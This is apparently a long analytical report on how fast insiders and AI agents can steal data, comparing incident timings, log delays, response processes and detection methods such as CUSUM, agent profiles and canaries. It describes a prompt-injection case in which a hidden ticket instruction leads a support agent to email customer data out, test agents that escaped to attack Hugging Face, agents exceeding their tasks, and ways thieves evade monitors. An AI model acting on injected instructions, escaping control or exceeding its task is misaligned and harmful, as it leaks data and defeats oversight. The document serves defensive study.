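CISA would count Qubole, a data-processing service, as an insider because it had standing permission to enter its customers' Amazon cloud accounts. Between October 14 and 26, 2026, someone used two stolen Qubole accounts to enter dozens of those customers' systems. AndreyEx's *Хакеры используют доверенный доступ к AWS для взлома нескольких облачных сред* reports that the thief collected 100 passwords and keys in seven minutes, according to the data security company Sentra. One customer lost millions of files. The thief repeated the same sequence in every account and downloaded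 everything the permissions allowed. A script is enough for work this uniform, as it was in the Drift thefts.

### The timings side by side

In the table, an independent check means that someone other than the victim, the attacker or the company reporting the case has examined the evidence.

| Case | Kind of access | Interval timed | Duration | Reported by | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
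| DTEX, file archive | Simulated employee directing an agent | Whole task, including transfer | 10 minutes | DTEX | None reported |
| DTEX, Salesforce summary | Simulated employee directing an agent | Whole task, email left unsent | 24 minutes | DTEX | None reported |
| Sysdig, database phase | Outsider with a stolen key | First login to the gateway server until the last copying command | 113 seconds | Clark | None reported |
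| Sysdig, whole chain | Outsider, software flaw and then stolen keys | Break-in until the last copying command | About 69 minutes | Clark | None reported |
| Microsoft, Key Vault | Outsider with a leaked application secret | Start of search until start of data theft | 5 minutes | Microsoft, via Help Net Security | None reported |
| Storm-3168, discovery | Hijacked machine identity | More than 300 lookups | 15.5 hours | Microsoft, via Biometric Update | None reported |
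| Storm-3168, deletion | A different hijacked machine identity | More than 100 deletion attempts | About 7 minutes | Microsoft, via Biometric Update | None reported |
| Kennedy's customer | Valid passwords and a login flaw | Attack until encryption | 14 minutes | Kennedy, via IBTimes UK | None, victim unnamed |
| Cathedral and Anthropic | Flaws in third-party software | Launch of agents until they got in | Under 12 hours | TechRadar | None reported, but Anthropic confirms the access |
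| Barracuda | Unused cloud key | Start until detection | 44 hours | *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* | None reported |
| Sygnia | Access key taken through a web application | First access until broad control | About 72 hours | Sygnia, via Infosecurity Magazine | None reported |
| Hugging Face | Escaped test agents, with accounts at other services | Dates of the attack | July 11–13 | OpenAI | METR examined the agents' behaviour |
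| Chainstack | Default password, then machine credentials | First access until cut-off | 5 days | Chainstack, via The Block | None reported |
| WorkOS | Predictable development credential | First access until discovery | 5 days | WorkOS, via Menow | Forensic firm matched both sides' records |
| nx victim (AI only in the first search) | Stolen developer token | Theft of token until administrator rights | Under 72 hours | Google, via The Hacker News | None reported |
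| Storm-2949 (no agent reported) | Hijacked employee accounts | Reading dozens of secrets | 4 minutes | Microsoft, via VPNCentral | None reported |
| Qubole (no agent reported) | Supplier's hijacked accounts | Collecting 100 passwords and keys | 7 minutes | Sentra, via AndreyEx | Wiz investigated the campaign, but the timing is Sentra's |

### Why an average would mislead

An average of these durations would have no clear meaning, because they measure different things. Sysdig's log alone supports four correct answers to how long the theft took. The database commands began within 30 seconds of each other, and the sessions on the gateway server lasted 113 seconds. The last command came five minutes and 52 seconds after the first use of a stolen cloud key, and nearly 69 minutes after the break-in. The company's response window opened when the attacker began to read credentials on the notebook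 server, over an hour before the agent first read a table and the database owner's window opened.

Some durations measure how fast the attacker worked, and others measure how long the defender took to notice or respond. The 113 seconds ended when the agent achieved its goal. The 44 hours at Barracuda ended when somebody noticed, and the five days at Chainstack ended when the company shut the attacker out. A better alarm would have shortened both without slowing the attacker. At WorkOS the agent had finished its bulk download before anyone noticed, so the five days reflect the company's monitoring much more than the agent's speed.

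None of the cases provides the copying rate r in the model of data loss. Clark gives a duration for the database theft but no volume. The largest loss, the millions of files taken through Qubole, has only a range of dates.

Fast cases also get more attention than slow ones. Google's investigators studied a campaign in which the attackers usually took about four hours to get from the first hijacked account to deep system access, and 15 minutes in the fastest case. @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡* gives both figures, but only the 15 minutes in its headline. Help Net Security's overview of ARTEX gives only the 15 minutes. A reader who saw only that figure would think the attackers were about 16 times as fast as they usually were.

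Failed attacks rarely produce a duration to measure. @IT reports that some of the agents lacked the permissions they needed, and that security software on the victims' computers stopped others from spreading. Help Net Security's overview describes a campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a human operator making the key decisions. The security company CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine of them. Some of the others may have lost data without CrowdStrike knowing, but any timing from this campaign covers only attacks that at least partly succeeded.

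The bias can also go in the other direction, because investigators can only time the attacks they notice. Google considers today's agent frameworks noisy. In one case, an agent checking its permissions produced 27 log events in 23 seconds, a pace that stands out from a person's. Someone who copies a few hundred records a day through an ordinary account produces no such burst, and if nobody notices the theft, its duration is never recorded. The same is true of an agent that finishes quickly and leaves nothing unusual in the log.

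These records probably cover true insiders worst. When an employee signs in to steal data, investigators have no unfamiliar location or stolen key to start from. The employer may never recognise the theft, and if it does, it has less reason to publish the details. Security vendors write mostly about intruders.

For planning, an interval that matches the type of insider is safer to use than the headline number. For the account manager, who does not need to search for the data or break in, the closest match is the 30 seconds between the first and last database commands in Sysdig's log, plus the time to copy a table as large as the real one. For a contractor who has a login but does not know the systems, the closest match is the 113 seconds on the gateway server. Either figure shows that a theft can finish before a response that takes an hour, but neither measures how often this happens.

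## Why do response processes built around people act too late?

In the example, the employer took 160 minutes to stop the account manager's export. An hour passed before the people responding knew about it, and they then spent 90 minutes deciding what to do. An AI agent on the direct route would have finished within the first two minutes. Neither quicker decisions nor a quicker log would, on its own, have stopped the agent from taking the table.

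### One read, stage by stage

The table follows the first record the account manager exported, from 14:00 until she lost her access. All the durations are assumptions, and those for the human stages will vary by company.

| Stage | Duration | Time at the end | Records she exports meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sales system records the read | Under 1 second | 14:00 | A few |
| The log reaches the SIEM | 10 minutes | 14:10 | 10,000 |
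| The hourly rule runs and raises an alert | 50 minutes | 15:00 | 50,000 |
| The alert waits in a queue until an analyst acknowledges it | 20 minutes | 15:20 | 20,000 |
| The analyst gathers context | 25 minutes | 15:45 | 25,000 |
| The analyst consults human resources and the legal department | 35 minutes | 16:20 | 35,000 |
| The group approves the cut-off | 10 minutes | 16:30 | 10,000 |
| An administrator disables the account and ends the session | 10 minutes | 16:40 | 10,000 |

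Each stage has a sensible purpose. Comparing every account with its baseline takes computing power, so the company does it once an hour. The analyst's checks and the call to human resources reduce the risk of locking out an innocent colleague. The delays also do fairly little harm when the thief is a person, who would take 0.1% of the table during ten minutes of discussion. In the same time, an agent copying 100 MB a second could copy the whole table six times.

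The people alone needed 100 minutes to respond. Even if they had needed no time, delays from the log and the rule would have left the account manager with access until 15:00. The agent needs 100 seconds, so the company would have to complete all the stages within that time, which is shorter than a phone call to the sales director.

A luckily timed check would make little difference. A record that arrives at a random moment waits 30 minutes on average for an hourly check. If the check had run at 14:10, just as the first record came in, it would have avoided the 50-minute wait, but the agent would already have finished more than eight minutes before.

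### When does the log arrive?

CloudTrail, which records activity in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account, delivers its logs about five minutes after an action on average, according to AWS's *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files*, but AWS does not guarantee this. CloudTrail can also flag unusual activity itself, but those records typically take up to 30 minutes to arrive. The security vendor Tracebit notes that the usual figure for CloudTrail's log delay was 15 minutes until AWS changed its documentation in March 2023. Tracebit's software processes each record within seconds of delivery, so it spends most of its detection time waiting for CloudTrail.

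Unless an administrator changes the default setting, CloudTrail will never show which files a thief read, however long responders wait. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* distinguishes management events, such as a login, from data events, which are operations on or within a resource, such as reading a stored file. By default, CloudTrail logs management events but not data events, according to AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*.

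Snowflake, a cloud service for storing and analysing large tables, keeps an access history of who read which table and column. A record may take up to 180 minutes to appear there, according to Snowflake's *ACCESS_HISTORY view*, which is longer than the 160 minutes the employer in the example took to cut off the account manager. Failed queries appear only in a separate query history, so the access history would not show an agent's wrong guesses at table names.

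Snowflake's *Account Usage* gives 180 minutes as the maximum delay and says the actual delay may be shorter. The delay also depends on which log the security team uses. Snowflake's *Organization Usage* lists a premium version of the access history that covers all of a customer's accounts and has a delay of under 15 minutes. Another set of views, the Information Schema, has no delay but keeps records for a shorter time. A company could have a fast log and still detect a theft late because its detection rule uses a slower one.

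In Microsoft 365, records of activity in email, files and Teams typically become available after 60 to 90 minutes, according to Microsoft's *Search the audit log*. Microsoft does not commit to a specific time, and records from other services may take longer.

Much faster logs are possible. For Workspace, its office software, Google lists a delay of a couple of minutes for Gmail and Drive file logs, but a couple of hours for the token log, which records when users give other applications access to their data. If an employee connects an agent to her account, the security team may see the files it read long before they see that she connected it. Google's summary reports on Drive take one to three days, so a team that relies on them loses most of the advantage of the fast log.

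Salesforce generates its daily log files during quiet hours on the day after an event, so the data is unavailable for at least a day. Its hourly files still take several hours.

The next table shows how much data could leave before the first record of the theft arrives, for the account manager at 1,000 records a minute and for an agent at 100 MB a second.

| Log | Documented delay | Records the account manager could export | Data an agent could copy |
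|---|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace, Drive and Gmail | A couple of minutes | About 2,000 | About 12 GB |
| AWS CloudTrail | About 5 minutes on average | 5,000 | 30 GB |
| Snowflake, premium access history | Under 15 minutes | Up to 15,000 | Up to 90 GB |
| Microsoft 365, core services | Typically 60 to 90 minutes | 60,000 to 90,000 | 360 to 540 GB |
| Snowflake, standard access history | Up to 180 minutes | Up to 180,000 | Up to 1.1 TB |
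| Salesforce, daily files | At least a day | At least 1.4 million | At least 8.6 TB |

With these delays, an agent could steal the 10 GB table before the first record arrived from any of the logs, though only just in Google's case. The theft would take longer on a slower service, but a small table takes much less time to copy. The agent in the Sysdig case spent only 113 seconds on the server that led to the database.

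A fast log helps more against an agent on the model route. At 10 million tokens a minute, the agent reads 40,000 records a minute. It would have read only 2% of the table by the end of CloudTrail's average logging delay, but 72% by the end of Snowflake's maximum delay.

This evidence applies to true insiders as well as intruders, because the provider's delay does not depend on who is using the account. The log delay in the model also includes the wait until the company collects the records. If a company collects them only every ten minutes, that wait can add as much as ten minutes to each figure.

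### Fast acknowledgement, large loss

Security teams often set a target for how quickly an analyst must acknowledge an alert. The ticket system records this time automatically, so managers can check it. But acknowledging an alert means only that someone has started to look at it, and the data export continues until containment takes effect.

Suppose one team acknowledges the account manager's alert after two minutes and then needs 90 minutes to decide, while another takes 20 minutes to acknowledge it and 20 to decide. If everything else stays the same, the export runs for 162 minutes with the first team and 110 with the second. Only the first team would meet a 15-minute target for acknowledging alerts, even though it lost 52,000 more records.

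Both teams would lose the whole table to a fast agent, and their acknowledgement times would be the same as before. An analyst who opens the alert within two minutes meets the acknowledgement target even if the agent finished an hour earlier. The target also doesn't cover anything that happens before the alert, or thefts that never trigger one.

DTEX recommends that companies report how long they take to contain incidents at each level of severity, and how much loss they prevented. DTEX sells products that it says improve these numbers, but these measures are closer to what matters than the time to open an alert. The time to contain still needs to start at the first unauthorised read. A team that starts the clock at the alert would report 100 minutes for the account manager and leave out the first 60,000 records.

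Prevented loss is harder to measure because nobody knows what the thief would have taken. The account manager copied 160,000 of the table's 10 million records. If she had planned to copy the whole table, the response prevented 98.4% of the loss, but if she wanted only the records she already had, it prevented none. Investigators can sometimes narrow down what a thief intended to take, for example by finding an export job with more records still queued.

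### What do 67 days measure?

The best-known statistics on insider incidents are in days. The Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), which DTEX sponsored, covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) reports that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident in 2025, down from 86 in 2023. The survey did not measure how long data took to leave, so the 67 days cannot be meaningfully compared with the agent's 100 seconds.

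*Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) defines an insider-related incident broadly, as one that diminishes an organisation's core data, networks or systems. This includes employees' own actions, as in this section's example, and attacks by outsiders with stolen credentials. More than half the incidents involved negligence or mistakes rather than theft. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* gives an average of 13.8 such incidents per organisation, out of the 25 incidents in DTEX's release.

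When a clerk emails a payroll file to the wrong address, the data is gone within seconds. The company may then spend weeks finding out who opened the file, asking them to delete it and informing the employees listed in it. If it counts this work as containment, it will record an incident lasting weeks, even though it had only seconds to prevent the loss.

An average also conceals how much the incidents vary. A company that contains nine incidents in one day each and a tenth after 661 days has an average of 67 days. The 2020 edition reported an average of 77 days and found that organisations contained only 13% of incidents in under 30 days (Ponemon, 2020). Even in one of those incidents, a company could have lost the whole customer table, because the account manager would need just under seven days to export it without a break.

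By the same reasoning, cutting containment time from 86 days to 67 would not protect any records in the example, but it may still save money. Containment costs an average of $247,587 per incident and is the most expensive phase, according to Help Net Security. In 2020, Ponemon found annual costs of $13.71 million where containment took more than 90 days and $7.12 million where it took less than 30. Part of that difference may arise because large, complicated incidents both cost more and take longer to contain.

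The survey cannot show how often insider incidents happen in general, because Help Net Security describes the participants as organisations that had at least one material insider incident in the past year. DTEX, which sells software for insider-risk programmes, credits mature programmes with reducing losses.

IBM's 2026 average of 247 days for data breaches covers the time to identify a breach as well as to contain it, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. Comparing it with Ponemon's 67 days would therefore not show that companies stop insiders sooner than outsiders. Neither figure measures how long a thief spent copying data.

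### Assumptions about people

Procedures for insider incidents assume certain things about how people behave. Some of these assumptions were already false for a thief using a stolen password. More of them are false for an AI agent, depending on who is directing it.

| Assumption | Employee directing an agent | Thief with an agent and a hijacked account | Agent that exceeds its task |
|---|---|---|---|
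| The insider works office hours | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The insider gets tired | Fails for the copying | Fails for the copying | Fails |
| The insider hesitates | Holds mainly before the first instruction | Weak | Partly holds, because the model may refuse or ask for permission |
| Colleagues can see a motive | May hold | Fails | Fails |
| A resignation date gives warning | Holds if she is leaving | Fails | Fails |

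An employee who exports customer records at three in the morning looks suspicious, but a background agent may have legitimate work at that hour. The people who would respond to an alert are also asleep then. If the account manager's alert came at 18:00 on a Friday and nobody looked at it until 9:00 on Monday, the export would run for another 63 hours and take 3.78 million more records. A scheduled script could already exploit this delay, but an agent can also deal with errors during the night that would have stopped the script.

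Fatigue used to slow thieves who had to read through data rather than just export it. A person searching thousands of customer notes for valuable details needs breaks and loses concentration, but an agent can keep reading until it reaches a usage limit or its budget runs out.

An employee who copies files by hand has many chances to reconsider, while one who directs an agent may have to decide only once. She might still hesitate if the agent asks for permission before it acts, as some do. In GitGuardian's test, the model also refused to use the credentials it had found. A company can't rely on either safeguard, because the employee may approve every request or choose a different model.

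Managers may notice that an employee is angry about a missed promotion, and human resources knows when she will leave. Both clues remain useful if she directs an agent to take data, since the motive is still hers. Neither clue exists when an agent takes data because it misinterpreted its task, so a company that increases monitoring only for departing staff would miss the incident.

### Are human insiders slow?

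The Akhter case shows how quickly people can act without an AI agent. Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a Washington, D.C., company that supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. On February 18, 2025, the company fired both in an online meeting after discovering Sohaib's felony conviction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*.

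The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives approximate times for what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | The company has dismissed the brothers and disables Sohaib's account |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to connect and fails, while Muneeb gets in |
| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb locks other users out of an agency's database and orders its deletion |
| 4:58 p.m. | He deletes a Department of Homeland Security database |
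| 4:59 p.m. | He asks an AI tool how to clear the logs after deleting databases |
| 5:52 p.m. | The deletions end, with about 96 databases gone |
| 6:22 to 6:28 p.m. | He copies about 1,805 files from his company laptop to a USB drive |
| 6:31 p.m. | He removes the drive |

The deletions took 56 minutes, or one database every 35 seconds, and ended 62 minutes after the dismissal. If the indictment is correct, so are the reports of about an hour. But the Justice Department wrote in its press release after Sohaib's trial that the deletions took several hours. It may have been referring loosely to the whole evening, since Muneeb was still creating an archive file on the laptop at 11:16 p.m.

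The convictions do not confirm every minute of the timeline alleged in the indictment. Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. In May, a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, among other charges.

AI does not explain the speed. Muneeb began deleting three minutes before his first recorded question to the AI tool. According to the indictment, the brothers used the tool when they did not know the database commands they needed, and Muneeb issued the commands himself. The tool's advice may have saved them some time.

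The deletions are a poor guide to copying speed, as in the Storm-3168 attack. The six minutes with the USB drive, when Muneeb copied about 300 files a minute, are better evidence on data theft. The indictment gives no file sizes, so that count cannot be converted into the rate r. Because the files were already on his laptop, cutting his network connection would not by itself have stopped him from copying them.

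If the company had needed 160 minutes to respond to the first deletion, like the employer in the example, it would have acted at 7:36 p.m. By then, all the databases would have been gone for an hour and 44 minutes, and the USB drive would have been out of the laptop for more than an hour.

The human warning signs were present, too. The company had chosen the exact time of the dismissal, and two people who had just lost their jobs had an obvious motive. Fear of the consequences did not stop them. At 5:14 p.m., Sohaib said, "They're gonna probably raid this place," but the deletions continued for another 38 minutes. The dismissal alone was enough for the company to know, without logs or an analyst, that Muneeb should no longer have access. It had shut out Sohaib by 4:55 p.m. but left Muneeb's account working.

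The same case includes a much slower theft, which shows that the length of an insider incident depends on which part of it one measures. According to the Justice Department, Sohaib looked up the password of a person who had filed a discrimination complaint and gave it to Muneeb on February 1, more than two weeks before the dismissal. The indictment also accuses Muneeb of transferring about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network and using stolen logins in a fraud that continued until December 2025.

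The brothers were unusual employees, since both had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015 and Muneeb had access to many agencies' databases. Cases with this much damage are also more likely to reach court than cases in which a salesman copies a customer list. This one case cannot show how fast insiders usually act, but it does show that a response process that takes hours can be too slow even when the insider is human.

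## What can be detected before the data has gone?

A sudden bulk copy from a quiet account is easy to notice. Software that monitors queries as they happen can detect a jump from two to 60 queries a minute in about five seconds. If an approved agent already makes 50 queries a minute on the account, detecting a rise to the same 60 takes about 14 minutes. Other signals, such as a read that has nothing to do with the agent's task, depend less on speed. Most of the evidence for these signals comes from vendors, laboratory tests and attacks by outsiders.

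### Reading more than usual

The most obvious signal is an account that reads more than it normally does. Software counts each account's queries, or the rows or bytes it reads, and compares the count with the account's baseline. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), CISA now advises organisations to improve detection of high-volume bursts. CISA was responding to outside attackers who use agents, but an employee who exports a table produces the same kind of burst.

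On the direct route, one command can copy a whole table. This adds only one to a count of queries, but it would show clearly in a count of rows or bytes. Neither count catches a theft that is small but valuable. For example, the account manager could copy the 30 most valuable contracts without exceeding her usual few dozen records a day.

A baseline is also less useful for a machine identity that routinely copies a lot of data. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) cites a warning in Microsoft's documentation that a thief with an application's secret can mix his activity with the application's usual operations. If the application exports the customer table every night, a second export at about the same time may look like a retry of a failed job.

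Security teams also have to choose whose activity the software adds up, and counting by network address is easy to evade. Suppose a thief sends 60 queries a minute from one account through 30 addresses. Each address sends two a minute, which looks normal, but the account still makes 60. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft found attackers who use ARTEX vary their addresses to get past simple filters. Counting by address can also make normal activity look suspicious, because a whole office may share one address. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends setting limits for each account, API token and session, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports.

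Counting by identity works less well against someone who spreads an attack over many identities. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 failed attempts to sign in to Microsoft 365, peaking at 2,900 a minute. It used password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts, so that each account has only a few failures. Cybersecurity360 notes that Microsoft recorded no successful sign-ins from the attack. An employee who steals through her own account cannot spread her activity this way unless she also controls service accounts or agents with their own identities.

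### How quickly can software notice a rise?

In the earlier example, software compared the account manager's activity with her baseline once an hour. Sequential change detection instead updates the evidence with every new count. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) describes the standard method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), and credits it to the statistician Page.

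Suppose an account normally makes *a* queries a minute and would make *b* a minute during a theft. Suppose also that the queries arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. A minute with *n* queries then gets this score, where ln is the natural logarithm:

score = n × ln(b/a) − (b − a)

The software gives each minute of activity a score, which is positive if the minute looks more like theft than normal work and negative if it looks more like normal work. It adds each score to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Without the reset, months of normal work would build up a large negative total, and a theft would have to cancel it out before it could trigger an alarm.

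The threshold depends on how many false alarms the company will accept. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) explains that a threshold of ln F is enough to keep false alarms at least F observations apart on average. If the company checks each account once a minute and accepts one false alarm per account a year, F is 525,600 and the threshold is about 13.2.

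The formula for the average delay goes back to Lorden's *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971):

mean delay ≈ ln F / I, where I = b × ln(b/a) − (b − a)

I is the information gained per minute, which equals the average score of a minute during the theft. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that an alarm needs ln F units of evidence and each observation supplies I of them, so the delay is ln F divided by I.

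The table applies the formula to three accounts, each with one false alarm a year. The last column shows how many queries beyond the normal number the thief makes before the alarm.

| Account | Queries a minute, before and during the theft | Information per minute | Mean delay | Extra queries before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet account, fast thief | 2, then 60 | 146 | About 5 seconds | 5 |
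| Quiet account, slow thief | 2, then 3 | 0.22 | About an hour | 61 |
| Account an agent already uses | 50, then 60 | 0.94 | About 14 minutes | 140 |

A single minute of 60 queries from the fast thief scores 146, 11 times the threshold. Evidence against the slow thief builds up very slowly, because a minute with three queries adds only 0.22 to the total and a minute with two subtracts 0.19.

These delays are approximate because the formula becomes exact only as false alarms become extremely rare. The results also depend somewhat on how often the software counts, since software that counts once a minute cannot raise an alarm after five seconds. If it counts every second, the formula gives 7 seconds for the fast thief, 80 minutes for the slow one and 18 minutes on the agent's account. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) provides an upper bound that does not require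 false alarms to be rare. For the fast thief, with counts every second, that bound is about 10 seconds.

None of these figures includes the log delay. In the account manager's case, continuous detection would have removed the 50-minute wait for the hourly check and prevented the theft of 50,000 records. The first log record would still have taken ten minutes to arrive, and a fast agent can take the data in less time than that.

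*Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016) shows that CUSUM is optimal for a class of processes that includes these Poisson cases, but only if each additional minute of delay does the same harm. That condition fits a thief who copies at a constant rate, but not an agent that takes the most sensitive records first.

### Fast thieves, slow thieves and busy accounts

The fast thief on the quiet account and the thief on the agent's account each bring the account's total to 60 queries a minute. The alarm takes more than 150 times as long on the agent's account, because the theft adds only a fifth to that account's normal traffic. If each query returns 1,000 rows, the thief on the agent's account steals 140,000 rows before the alarm, almost as many as the account manager took in total.

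Speed makes a theft easier to notice, but every agent a company approves raises the normal level of activity, which can hide a theft. This is a reason to give agents their own identities. If an employee and her agent share an account, the agent's normal work can hide a burst of activity that would be unusual for her alone.

A thief can also hide by slowing down. Ramtin and colleagues studied an adversary who knows how many false alarms the defender tolerates and stays close enough to normal behaviour to exploit that tolerance. Against an ordinary thief, doubling the time between false alarms adds little to the detection delay, about three minutes for the slow thief in the table. Against this adversary, the delay grows in proportion to the time between false alarms, so doubling one roughly doubles the other. The result is purely theoretical, but an employee is more likely than an outsider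 to know how her company's alarms work. She also has more time, since nobody expects her to leave the network.

Most of today's attack agents don't try to hide. According to Help Net Security, the UK's NCSC said in November 2026 that they "trade stealth for speed", but warned that developers may build stealthier ones. An agent that slowed down to avoid detection would lose most of its speed advantage, although it could still work through nights and weekends.

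The defender also has to guess the thief's speed in advance, because CUSUM needs a value for *b*. A detector set for a jump from two to 60 queries a minute gives a positive score only to minutes with at least 18. A minute with six queries, three times the normal number, would count as evidence against a theft. A company can run several detectors set to different speeds, but each one adds false alarms.

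### The cost of false alarms

Even one false alarm per account a year would give a company with 10,000 accounts about 27 a day. If an analyst spends 25 minutes gathering context for each, as in the account manager's case, this takes more than 11 hours of work a day. If the company has ten real thefts a year and detects them all, its analysts will see about 1,000 false alarms for every real theft.

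In theory, reducing false alarms adds little delay. To get only one false alarm a day across all 10,000 accounts, the company would have to limit each account to an average of one every 27 years. This raises the threshold from 13.2 to 16.5 and increases each delay in the table by a quarter. The slow thief would have 76 minutes instead of 61, and the fast thief would have less than two additional seconds.

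In practice the trade-off is probably worse, because activity on real accounts does not follow a Poisson process. A salesperson may open ten times as many records as usual at the end of a quarter, and an agent may send dozens of requests in a few seconds and then none for an hour. Raising the threshold slightly does little to prevent false alarms from such bursts, because they resemble theft. The company can give the detector more context, such as the date or the task, but must then keep that context up to date.

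How many false alarms are tolerable also depends on what an alarm does. An analyst can dismiss a false alert, but an automatic cut-off triggered by mistake stops somebody's work.

### The employee or her agent?

A rise in activity does not show whether the employee or an AI agent caused it. In DTEX's simulations, Claude Cowork ran under the employee's own account, but the difference was visible in her computer's process tree, which records which program started which. Cowork's desktop app started Claude Code with a consistent set of command-line options. It also repeatedly ran a Windows command that lists running programs and searched the list for other coding tools.

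DTEX also looks for bursts of new processes, bursts of file activity that no person triggered, and network requests at regular intervals. It says the process tree alone may justify an alert at a company that does not expect anyone to use Claude Code.

These patterns show that an agent is at work, but the work may be legitimate. If the company has approved Cowork, the patterns appear all day, which DTEX acknowledges makes detection less effective. A clear policy makes them more useful. For example, if only engineers may use Cowork, and never with cloud services, an agent that opens Salesforce on a salesperson's computer breaks the rules whether or not it steals anything.

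DTEX's software also could not capture the instructions from the employee's phone or directly record which files the agent read. Windows attributed the new archive to its own kernel, the core of the operating system, instead of to Cowork. An analyst could therefore know that an agent was active and that an archive had appeared, but could not prove that the agent had made it or what it contained.

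The process tree is also specific to one product on one computer. An update may change it. An agent that runs on a provider's servers with the employee's access token leaves no process tree on her computer.

### Reads outside the assigned task

An agent usually has a narrower job than a person, so software can check whether each action fits that job. Ben Naim (2026) illustrates this with an invented case in *How to Detect AI-Mediated Data Exfiltration in the Cloud*. Ben Naim works for ARMO, which sells this kind of detection.

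In his example, a customer-support agent has spent three weeks reading support tickets, writing answers and sending about 40 emails a day. One ticket contains a hidden instruction to look up the company's enterprise customers and email a summary to an outsider. Two seconds after opening the ticket, the agent reads 2,400 rows from a customer table it has never used. It then calls the email tool to send a 28-kilobyte email without first writing an answer to the ticket. Its largest previous email was 800 bytes.

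Ben Naim recommends alerting an analyst only when at least three such deviations occur close together, because each one alone could be harmless. The agent may read a new table because engineers renamed the old one, or send a long email because somebody asked for a long report. Waiting for all three reduces false alarms, but the third signal in his example is the email, and only the unusual read comes before the data starts to leave. If the email tool sends the message at once, an alarm that waits for all three signals comes too late to stop the theft.

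A company can also write down in advance what an agent may do, instead of learning it from past behaviour. In *Attestation is All You Need* (November 2026), Li, Niu and colleagues tested this with AEGIS, a prototype that protects shared research supercomputers against hijacked agents, which already hold a legitimate user's permissions.

In AEGIS, each agent has a profile that lists the files, network destinations and tools it may use and how much data it may move. A small program in the operating system records when the agent opens a file, starts a program or connects to the network. Once a second, AEGIS sends a signed summary to a central service, which compares it with the profile. AEGIS observes the agent on the machine where it runs, so it doesn't have to wait for a log.

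The researchers ran three trials of each of four classes of attack: instructions hidden in shared research files, instructions placed in a temporary folder that different users' jobs share, a compromised tool, and several agents working together to pass data out. AEGIS detected every attack, with a median delay of about 500 milliseconds.

That figure mainly reflects the design of the test. The researchers started each attack halfway through the one-second interval between checks, so the next check came half a second later. The delay fell to about 50 milliseconds with checks every 100 milliseconds, and rose to five seconds with checks every ten seconds. If attacks started at random moments, the delay would also average half an interval, but it could last almost a whole one.

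Data can still be lost in half a second. The attacks in the test sent out a median of between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the class, before AEGIS detected them. An agent copying 100 MB a second would move 50 MB in half a second, or 50,000 rows of the customer table.

The result also depended on having several kinds of rule. In a separate simulation, AEGIS missed one of the four attacks whenever the researchers removed its limits on data volume, its list of sensitive files, its check for agents passing data to one another, or its patterns for known malicious instructions. With only its rules about file locations, it missed all four. So did a simpler detector that compared each agent only with its own normal behaviour, although the researchers built that detector for the comparison.

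AEGIS would offer less protection against a dishonest employee. The user can write the profile, or a language model can derive it from the user's description of the task, so an employee who plans a theft could describe a task that needs the whole customer table. Li and colleagues recommend that a person review profiles where security matters most, which would help if the reviewer knows what the job requires. An employee who copies the data without an agent has no such profile.

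The researchers found no false alarms in 42 scripted actions across six ordinary workflows. Even if those actions were a random sample of normal work, this result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7% per action. At that rate, an agent making 50 queries a minute would trigger three or four false alarms every minute. The true rate may be far lower, but finding out would require measurements on working agents. DTEX and Ben Naim give no false-alarm rates for agent accounts in everyday use either.

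### Canary records

A canary is a planted record or credential that no legitimate task needs. It requires no baseline, because even a single use is suspicious, however slowly the thief works. The UK's NCSC recommends placing canaries where no legitimate user would go, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Canaries can also delay an intruding agent and keep it away from real data.

Agents seem particularly likely to touch decoys. Help Net Security reports that Ireland's cyber security centre expects this because today's attack agents are methodical and put speed ahead of stealth. @IT reports that Microsoft saw less attack traffic and highly precise detection where organisations had placed decoys. But both reports describe outsiders exploring an unfamiliar network. An employee who copies the records of customers she knows has no reason to open a fictitious one, and a database administrator may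 know where the decoys are.

Detection in a large table depends on the number of canaries. If a company scatters them at random and a thief copies from the first row to the last, the thief reaches a single canary after half the table on average. With 99 canaries, the thief reaches the first after about 1% of the table, or 100,000 of the 10 million rows. An agent copying 100 MB a second would get that far in one second, while the account manager would need 100 minutes. There is about an 80% chance that the 160,000 records she took would include at least one canary, assuming she chose customers without regard to which were real.

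The type of canary also matters. A planted password typically raises an alarm only when somebody tries to log in with it. It would not have raised one in GitGuardian's test, because the model refused to use the credentials that the agent had found. These included an Amazon key that the researchers had deleted in the next version of the code, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026). A canary that triggers when someone reads it would have worked, but only if the system logs reads, and CloudTrail does not log reads of stored files by default.

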